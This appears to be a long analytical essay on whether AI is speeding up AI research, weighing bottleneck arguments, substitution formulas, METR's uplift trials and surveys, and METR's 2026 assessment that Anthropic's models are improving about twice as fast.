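Progress can speed up without meeting this standard. Suppose one improvement takes 100 units of work and the next takes 150, but by then the laboratory can do twice as much work a month. The second improvement takes three quarters as long as the first, even though it requires more work. If the laboratory got its extra capacity by buying chips, the economists would not call the acceleration self-sustaining either, so the two tests give the same result.

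The two tests can give different results when AI supplies the capacity, depending on what counts as work. In Eth and Davidson's explosive example, the first doubling takes 2 papers and the second takes 3. But each AI researcher needs only half as much computation by the second doubling, so the computation needed falls from 2 units to 1.5. The example fails Sunehag's test if work means papers and passes if it means computation. Sunehag recommends counting human and machine work separately, because a laboratory that hands research over to AI may use fewer staff hours and more computation for each improvement.

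## The view that bottlenecks will keep the gains modest

Many people who use AI in their research accept that it makes them faster but doubt that the gains will keep growing. They expect that research will eventually be limited by something AI can't supply in bulk, such as computing power, data or good judgement. Such an input is a bottleneck if a shortage of it limits the whole process, however plentiful the other inputs become.

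The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls this view "lossy self-improvement" in an Interconnects essay of that name from about March 2026. He agrees that models are becoming central to building models, but runaway self-improvement would also require each model to bring bigger improvements than the last, with no efficiency lost along the way. Lambert expects the opposite, with more repetition and waste as a company adds agents and compute. He predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, but that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

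Testing this prediction requires a scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is a reasonable choice. Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled since October 2025, but this doesn't refute Lambert, because progress can still be linear after a single increase in slope. He would be wrong if the pace rose again in 2027 and again in 2028.

Charles Jones, the economist behind the 1995 model of innovation, has made a more general argument about "weak links": when a job needs several steps, improving one of them helps less and less because the others hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues cite him on a case from AI research, where extra computing power for AI researchers gradually loses its value if people still have to do part of the work. If a laboratory keeps its staff and experiment compute fixed and repeatedly doubles its AI labour, Jones's argument predicts that each doubling will bring a smaller percentage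 gain than the last. If the percentage gain stays the same through many doublings, the argument fails for that laboratory.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI will matter most in research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that R&D has contributed only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity. They also think research jobs are harder to automate than they look, because most of a researcher's tasks depend on abilities other than reasoning, such as acting independently and keeping track of a long project. They argue that once AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs, which are worth more in total.

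Their point about economic value could be right even if AI research kept accelerating. The point about difficulty is more relevant here, and it would be wrong if AI could replace a company's AI researchers years before it could do most other jobs. This seems quite possible, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers, a program can check many of its results, and AI companies know this work better than any other.

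### Experiment compute

A shortage of compute for experiments is the most convincing of the proposed bottlenecks. An AI may come up with a thousand ideas overnight, but a laboratory can test only as many as it has the chips for.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about this problem with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 fast digital copies replacing each employee, the same 900-fold increase in thinking as in Forethought's ASARA scenario, while compute for experiments and training grew only at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. The table shows their answers converted into speedups, grouped by how much ordinary progress they were asked to imagine.

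| Researcher | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Another period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | | | 3.3 (5 years) |
| 3 | | | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | |

Even the most optimistic researcher thought 900 times the thinking would give only 20 times the progress. The researchers disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress in under four months, but expected the next seven years of progress to take about three years, as one would expect if the easy improvements ran out. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow.

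Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible would make them 5% faster, while Researcher 3 thought it would make them ten times as fast. One interviewee warned that some methods work only in large models. For example, training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2 although it works well on GPT-3, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models would have rejected it.

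Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. It thinks they are most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so a broader group might have given lower numbers. The copies in the scenario also had extra chips to run on, which a real company would have to take from something else. But they were assumed to be no cleverer than the staff, and the interviews took place in March 2024, when few researchers had worked with capable agents.

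### How far labour can replace compute

The effect of so much extra labour depends on how well it can make up for missing chips. A standard formula from economics shows how much this matters. Suppose the pace of progress P depends on research labour L, human and AI together, and experiment compute E, and that all three equal 1 today:

$$P = \left(0.55\,L^{\rho} + 0.45\,E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

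The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is lower when the inputs are harder to swap. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes L^0.55 × E^0.45, a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli (2026) also uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The table gives the speedup when labour grows and experiment compute stays the same.

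| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 times | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 900 times | 2.2 | 11 | 42 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 24 | Unlimited |

The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 would fit an elasticity between about 0.5 and 0.9. At about 0.5, experiment compute is a severe bottleneck, and no amount of AI labour would make progress 2.5 times as fast. Near 0.9, research could go more than ten times as fast without more chips.

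A small gain in labour gives nearly the same speedup in every column, so the effects of the first doubling are very weak evidence about which column is right. A laboratory that has become 1.4 times as fast is consistent with what both sceptics and enthusiasts expect.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of research labour and compute. If a company buys many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper, one can probably substitute easily for the other. Their results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the final training runs do. If they do, researchers with a fixed stock of chips will be able to test fewer ideas every year.

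Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The table suggests that doubling is too small a change to distinguish between elasticities this way. With twice the researchers, a manager would have to tell a speedup of 1.4, at an elasticity of 0.5, from one of 1.5, at an elasticity of 1. With ten times the researchers, the speedups would be 2.0 and 3.5.

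A company is also unlikely to keep its compute fixed because, as Tadepalli points out, when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. A large speedup at a laboratory therefore may not show that AI labour can accelerate research without more compute. Tadepalli estimates that, after counting this extra compute, AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

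### The slow corporations

AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* applies the compute argument to cuts in labour. If research were mostly limited by chips, a company should be able to lose most of its labour without slowing down much. The post compares three imaginary companies, each with a total of 10 million chip-years of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
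|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at today's companies | Similar to today's companies | The world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's staff are AIs that work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp's staff have plenty of chips but only a week to think.

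The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a speedup of at least 10, and the post's best guess is 20. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to struggle but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at about the amount companies have now. Slow-thinking aliens with SlowCorp's labour could have wrongly assumed that extra labour would stop being useful at about the amount they had.

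A sceptic can still consistently believe that losing researchers would be ruinous and that adding them would help little. With an elasticity of 0.5 in the formula above, dividing labour by 250 would make progress about 140 times slower, but multiplying it by 250 would make progress only 2.2 times as fast. The aliens would also have a clue that they were short of labour, because at that elasticity almost any gain they could buy would come from adding more of it. Today's companies spend heavily on both staff and chips, which suggests that neither is as scarce as the aliens' labour.

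AI Futures Project replies that spending is a poor guide, because companies can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, whatever they pay. It adds that the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years to 2025, so it would be a strange coincidence if the present mix of people and chips were exactly right.

Readers of the post raised a different problem. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary training run in its week. If AI research had always worked under those conditions, companies would have learned to spread a run over far more chips and finish it in a day. A SlowCorp that had adapted this way would do better than the one in the story, so labour matters less than the comparison suggests. Nobody can say how much better, so the figure of 10 is hard to defend. The thought experiment is still useful against anyone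 who thinks compute is the limit but hasn't considered what losing labour would do.

### Training compute

The final training run might be the bottleneck instead. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but shortages of power or money could slow that growth. If better models need bigger runs, even very capable AI researchers would have to wait for more chips.

Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues strengthens this worry. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, has improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, these rates compound to 8-fold and 98-fold gains, respectively. A company that stopped building bigger models would therefore probably lose much of the gain from better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress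 (v2)*, which draws on the same research, attributes most of the improvement in core learning methods to the 2017–2018 switch to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, and a 2022 correction to how companies trained it.

The evidence may be out of date. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the experiments covered only six techniques and left out many of those used in the recent Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has layers made of 257 small specialised parts, of which only nine work on any given piece of text. Because of these omissions, the experiments can't settle how much recent progress depends on scale, though a list of untested techniques doesn't show how much each contributes.

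A more recent claim by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is harder for the sceptics to answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

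Kaplan also compared models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, with their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. The later models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on tasks and rewarded for good results. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than both GPT-4o and o3 but scored 137, lower than o3.

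This is strong evidence against the claim that every large gain needs a much bigger pretraining run. It also weakens the objection that each generation takes months to train, which Forethought names as one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. A company with three-month runs can train only four generations a year in sequence, but it can improve a model several times between runs without starting from scratch.

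The figures don't show that compute has stopped mattering, because reinforcement learning and the experiments that lead to better algorithms also need it. A company could spend little on training its final models after spending heavily on learning how to do so. Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the argument from training compute but barely affects the argument from experiment compute. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

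### Data from the physical world

Some of the data AI needs can't come from a computer. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the examples of robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, where researchers have to check their progress against the physical world. Extra AI researchers would still have to wait for the measurements, however many there were.

Another interviewee described a way round the shortage for work that only requires thinking. A company could organise many AIs to work on a hard problem together, then train the next model on what they produced. This could work well in mathematics, where a computer can reject a wrong proof. In fields without such a check, the next model might learn the group's mistakes.

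Cunningham and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as giving the model more data. If that continues, better algorithms will ease the data shortage, so the shortage seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. A sceptic who relies on this bottleneck should predict that AI will keep improving quickly at programming and mathematics while robots improve much more slowly. The prediction would be wrong if robots improved as quickly without a comparable increase in data from real machines.

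### Research judgement

Lambert thinks today's agents are good at the wrong kind of research. They can lower a model's error on one test, but the best researchers balance many goals at once and make several ideas work together. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. Software that would design AI models automatically caused great excitement during his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

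Published results partly support him. Cunningham and colleagues note that models in the first half of 2026 generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. They cite one study in which judges rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found AI weak in taste and execution. They also caution that benchmark questions differ from the problems that arise in training a real language model.

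Lambert expects models to level off at research because there are too many things to try and too many goals to meet at once. His prediction would be supported only if several generations of models brought little further gain on research problems of this kind, so results from one moment can't test it.

The value of better judgement is uncertain as well. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that choosing experiments nearly perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", since results are noisy and past experiments are a limited guide. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI that could spot them would help a great deal. If the first is right, AI's poor judgement is less of a bottleneck, because good human judgement doesn't add much, but superhuman judgement would also bring only a small gain.

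### Many agents with the same ideas

Adding agents may also stop helping because they think alike. Lambert cites Amdahl's law and gives the example of a researcher who gains a lot by moving from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem before long, since copies of similar models tend to find similar solutions. A thousand research groups could make only twenty distinct discoveries between them.

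The largest penalty for adding workers in the discussion of the slow corporations came from studies of software engineering, in which output grows only as the number of workers to the power 0.4, so 50 times as many workers do about 5 times as much. This penalty applies only to adding workers. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast has no extra workers to coordinate with, although it still has to wait for its experiments.

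AIs may also coordinate better than people. One of Forethought's interviewees said human companies lose a lot to poor communication and to projects of doubtful value. Researcher 3 thought better allocation of staff and chips could make a project 10 to 100 times as fast, while Researcher 5 put the gain at 5%. Because people who do this work disagree so much, nobody should be confident about whether the gains from parallel research have a low limit.

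### What a sceptic has to specify

The claim "there will be bottlenecks" can't turn out false, because every process has one. To make a testable claim, a sceptic has to name the bottleneck, the speedup at which it will limit further gains, and the date by which that limit should be observable.

Each bottleneck would leave different signs. If experiment compute is the limit, a company that adds agents without adding chips will hardly speed up its research, and its experiments will wait longer for a free machine. If judgement is the limit, AI will keep improving on tasks with a clear score, but researchers will spend as much time as ever choosing projects and rejecting bad results. If the limit is that agents think too much alike, they should produce more and more duplicate findings.

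The speedup matters because a limit can exist without having any effect yet. METR found no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further progress, though thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. A limit that takes effect at five times the old pace would probably not be noticeable at a company going twice as fast as before. The finding counts against a ceiling of 1.5 times the old pace, but it is little evidence for or against a ceiling of 5 or 10 times.

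The date in a prediction should depend on when the speedup would pass the claimed ceiling if it kept growing. Anthropic's capabilities index was rising at about twice its old rate by October 2026. If that rate doubled again over the next year, it would pass three times the old rate around May 2027. A sceptic who puts the ceiling at three times the old rate could therefore predict that the index will still be rising more slowly than that at the end of 2027, even if Anthropic keeps adding AI labour as fast as before. A rate four times the old one would refute this prediction. If the rate were 2.5 times the old one, the prediction would hold, but the sceptic would still need evidence of the named bottleneck, since Anthropic might instead have slowed down for safety or run short of money.

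## Does faster work mean faster progress?

If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the number of projects a researcher finishes will grow by a smaller factor, and the rate at which the laboratory's models improve will grow by a smaller factor still. An engineer who can't imagine working without AI again may be right about how much it helps with the job and still overestimate how much it has sped up progress.

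### From a faster task to a faster researcher

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction s of the time goes on a part that becomes β times as fast, the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/\beta}$$

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of a 50-hour week coding, and AI makes the coding 10 times as fast. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 2, the other 30 hours stay the same, and the same work now takes 32 hours. The researcher is about 1.56 times as fast (50/32). Even if the coding took no time, the speedup would be only about 1.67 (50/30).

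This calculation assumes that nothing else gets faster, that the researcher can't do other work while the AI codes, and that the mix of work stays the same. Small changes outside coding can change the result a lot. If AI also made the other 30 hours of work 1.3 times as fast, the speedup would be 2.0, more than instant coding alone could give. If the researcher instead spent an extra 5 hours a week checking the AI's code, the speedup would fall to 1.35.

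The mix of work rarely stays the same, because people do more of whatever has become cheap. Cunningham (2025) gives a formula that allows for this:

$$\left((1-s) + s\,\beta^{\varepsilon-1}\right)^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

ε is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, which measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. In the example, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a speedup of 1.9, and as the elasticity approaches 1, the speedup approaches 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Cunningham warns against assuming a constant elasticity when the time savings are as large as the tenfold saving here, so 2.5 is only a rough guide.

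### Speed and value

"How much faster are you?" has several correct answers once people change what they work on. An example from METR (2026) shows how far apart those answers can be. An engineer splits an 8-hour day equally between documents, which take 1 hour each, and changes to a program, which take 5 hours each. AI then cuts the time for a change to 1 hour but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends 4 hours on each kind of work, so daily output stays at 4 documents but rises from 0.8 changes to 4.

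| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the engineer do the old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| How much more valuable is the new day's work? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| How much longer would the new day's work have taken without AI? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 |

The middle row assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and changes, so each additional change adds less value if the number of documents doesn't keep up. Under some simplifying assumptions, METR shows that the answers come in this order whenever people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to maximize value.

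Value is what matters for research, but the last question is probably the easiest to answer, because people only have to think about what they just did. The answer can be very large even when the work adds little value. METR calls a low-value task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. By METR's arithmetic, the academic is 3.9 times as fast as before (0.9 for the rest of the week plus 3 for the website), even if nobody needed the website.

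### From researchers to the laboratory

A laboratory also needs compute for its experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply any. Suppose compute is fixed and the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.4. If AI makes the labour four times as effective, progress becomes 4^0.4, or about 1.74, times as fast. Each doubling of effective labour raises the pace by about a third.

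The 1.74 figure depends on the fourfold gain being a gain in value across all the research staff, and on labour continuing to make up for scarce compute as easily as it does now. If labour can't do this, the result is lower, for example 1.43 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute. A higher exponent or more chips would raise the result, but the part due to chips wouldn't be attributable to AI.

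Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of labour and compute appeared earlier, works through a fourfold gain in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In this scenario, everyone at the company does everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. That is a bigger gain than having four times as many people, because more people would have to coordinate. With an exponent of 0.55, algorithmic progress becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make progress 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast, respectively.

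Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and faster researchers don't speed up the growth in compute. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to training compute, so a fourfold gain in labour makes overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

The next table shows how much the tenfold gain in coding would speed up progress under two sets of assumptions. The low column uses Amdahl's law and an exponent of 0.4. The high column uses an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work and an exponent of 0.55. Both use Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training compute.

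| Speedup in | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 10 |
| The researcher's output | 1.56 | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| AI progress as a whole | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The last step may be too pessimistic. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent models suggests that algorithms contribute more than two thirds of progress. If so, less of the gain is lost at that step.

The same reasoning explains how Anthropic could say in April that AI had multiplied its pace of progress by well under two, while its researchers were each getting more than twice as much done. Kwa estimated a 2.8-fold gain per researcher for METR. With Greenblatt's exponent, that gain makes research 1.77 times as fast.

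Anthropic's conversion seems far more conservative. It estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40-fold if the uplift was 4-fold. Greenblatt thinks a little over 5-fold would be enough, and reads AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8-fold. For 40-fold to be right under Greenblatt's split, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which is below the range Greenblatt finds plausible. Anthropic may have meant only that its staff would be claiming a 40-fold gain by the time progress had really doubled, a reading Greenblatt also suggests. That would make sense if the staff's answers mostly reflect their general impressions.

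### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

All these conversions depend on a reliable figure for how much AI helps people. METR tried to get one with a randomised trial in early 2025. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on established open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

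Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Instead, AI increased it by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had reduced the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

METR examined 20 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools, and concluded that the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause. But 16 people who know their code very well are a poor guide to programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the data, assuming that effects vary as much as they do in medical and economic trials, and estimated a 66% to 79% chance of a slowdown. A repeat of the trial could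 plausibly have found anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking almost three times as long.

The 19% slowdown is out of date because the tools are now much better. The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured still matters because most of the later evidence is people's beliefs about their own speed.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

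By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 10%.

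Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. If they gave up on the hardest ones, working without AI would have looked faster than it was. Others did something unrelated while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

METR thinks its results are probably a lower bound on the true effect, and that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The gain in value that the results miss may be smaller than the gain in time they miss, because the tasks developers held back could include some they wouldn't have bothered with before AI.

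METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part. METR would also need a larger group to get an equally precise answer.

Another approach is to study work people have already done with AI, so that nobody has to stop using it. METR's *Notes* reports that Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code. For each person and day, Deng divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it (METR, 2026). Deng counted only 10-minute periods in which the person typed a message, so the measure would miss half an hour spent reading Claude's code without typing. METR treats this kind of estimate as an upper bound on the gain in productivity. The transcripts also cover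 only the work people chose to give to Claude, including any Cadillac tasks.

### How the question changes the answer

Most of the recent evidence comes from surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, more than a third of them academics and PhD students. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording of the question, compared with 3x for speed. METR asked how many months people would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves their team would have to hire if the copies had no AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The months and fraction questions were designed to give equivalent answers, since someone who needs two months to do a month's work produces half the value in the same time, but the answers differed noticeably.

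Looking back, the respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3. METR's first trial was under way that month, and the developers in it also believed that AI was making them faster, so a vague memory of having been faster is a weak check.

METR has other reasons to doubt the high answers. Its own staff, who know about the gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views about AI.

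People also confuse their own output with their company's progress. The AI 2027 forecasters asked a handful of current and former frontier researchers, mostly in late 2024, how much AI was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress. The answers ranged from about 1.05 to 2. Judging by their other answers, at least two respondents hadn't understood the difference between faster labour and faster progress. Suppose AI makes a researcher's labour 1.3 times as productive. With an exponent of 0.4, the right answer is 1.11, so a researcher who answers 1.3 reports a gain of 30% instead of 11%. Such a mistake can carry over into forecasts, because one version of AI Futures Project's model takes present-day uplift as a starting point.

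### Fourfold and twelvefold at Anthropic

Anthropic's early staff surveys covered fewer than 20 people. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report that cited one of them and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers.

In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have been working on even without AI, which should have excluded Cadillac tasks. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about their present tasks instead. Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have considered such subtleties, and expects that the true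 gain was somewhat lower.

Greenblatt gave a much lower estimate, guessing with low confidence that AI was as useful as making everyone at Anthropic about 1.55 times as fast, which would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. This may have been too cautious. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below the near-doubling that METR reported in November.

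By October, the average gain reported in Anthropic's informal Slack polls had reached about 12, which The Indian Express describes as double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, people had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for individuals is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company. A few extreme answers can also distort an average. If nine people report a gain of 4 and one reports 84, the mean is 12 but the median is 4.

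The rise from about 6 to about 12 may be more informative than either number, because exaggeration by a constant factor would cancel out. With an exponent of 0.4, doubling the labour would make algorithmic progress about a third faster. But the exaggeration has probably grown, because better agents make more Cadillac tasks possible and people gradually forget how long the work takes by hand. One Anthropic employee said in the spring that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

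### A study that would settle it

A laboratory could measure AI's effect on progress directly by randomly choosing some of its research teams to work without AI for several months, then comparing how much training compute each team's discoveries saved. It wouldn't need researchers' estimates of their own speed or a formula to convert uplift into progress. To find the exponent on labour, it could randomly give some teams more staff and others more compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

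An experiment comparing teams with and without AI would need many teams, because research is partly luck. If a typical team's output is half or double the average, standard statistical formulas give about 16 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a speedup of 1.2 times would take about 230 in each group. Teams also share code and ideas, so the teams without AI would benefit from the other group's discoveries, and the measured effect would be too small.

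Few companies would take AI away from their researchers for months while competitors kept using it, and many of the researchers would probably object, as METR's developers did. A company that ran the trial might also keep the results to itself. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly in November that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". KSL reported that he also defended withholding details of what was driving the speedup, on the grounds that they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

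A laboratory with a new model could run an easier experiment by giving it to a random half of its teams a month early, so nobody would have to work without AI. The results would also help estimate how much extra research effort comes from each additional point on the capabilities index, which Cunningham and colleagues had to work out from staff estimates. But a month is too short to judge most algorithmic discoveries, so the laboratory would have to count something quicker, such as completed experiments, and would again need a conversion formula.

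Better surveys would take even fewer resources. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may give less biased answers. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they aren't a representative sample, and would ideally have an outside organisation question them.

The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but they had nothing at stake. To make respondents take the question seriously, METR suggests asking it again with a real chance that they will lose access for a month. If METR chose at random who lost access, it could also compare those people's work that month with everyone else's.

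## Are capabilities growing faster, and is AI the cause?

A laboratory's records of its models' scores over the years are better evidence about the pace of progress than its researchers' impressions of their own speed. Outsiders rarely see such records, but in August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine many of its own. METR's assessment, published on 5 November, is the fullest test so far of a claim about AI-driven acceleration. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Some public evidence supports the doubling, but most of the evidence about its cause is secret.

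### What METR saw and what it concluded

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. According to a list that thezvi quotes, they saw the scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it could study Anthropic's scores for them but not produce its own.

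METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part halfway through.

METR worded its main claim narrowly. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. This was a judgement based on everything the team had seen, and most, but not all, of the team shared it.

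The 1.9 figure is a separate, more limited result. It comes from a statistical fit to scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If it is right, Anthropic's scores rose as much in the past year as they would have in about two years at the old pace.

### How solid the 1.9 is

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score and ignores the choice of which models to include. A more serious problem is that the measured speedup depends on an estimate of how much harder one benchmark is than another. Suppose Anthropic's best model a year ago scored 50% on one benchmark, and its best model today scores 50% on a harder one. If the harder benchmark is 20 points higher on the capabilities index, Anthropic gained 20 points, but if it is 12 points higher, Anthropic gained 12.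 If the old pace was 10 points a year, the same test results give a speedup of either 2 or 1.2.

When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval alone would make 1.1 look nearly impossible. This problem is probably worst for the newest models, because models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks.

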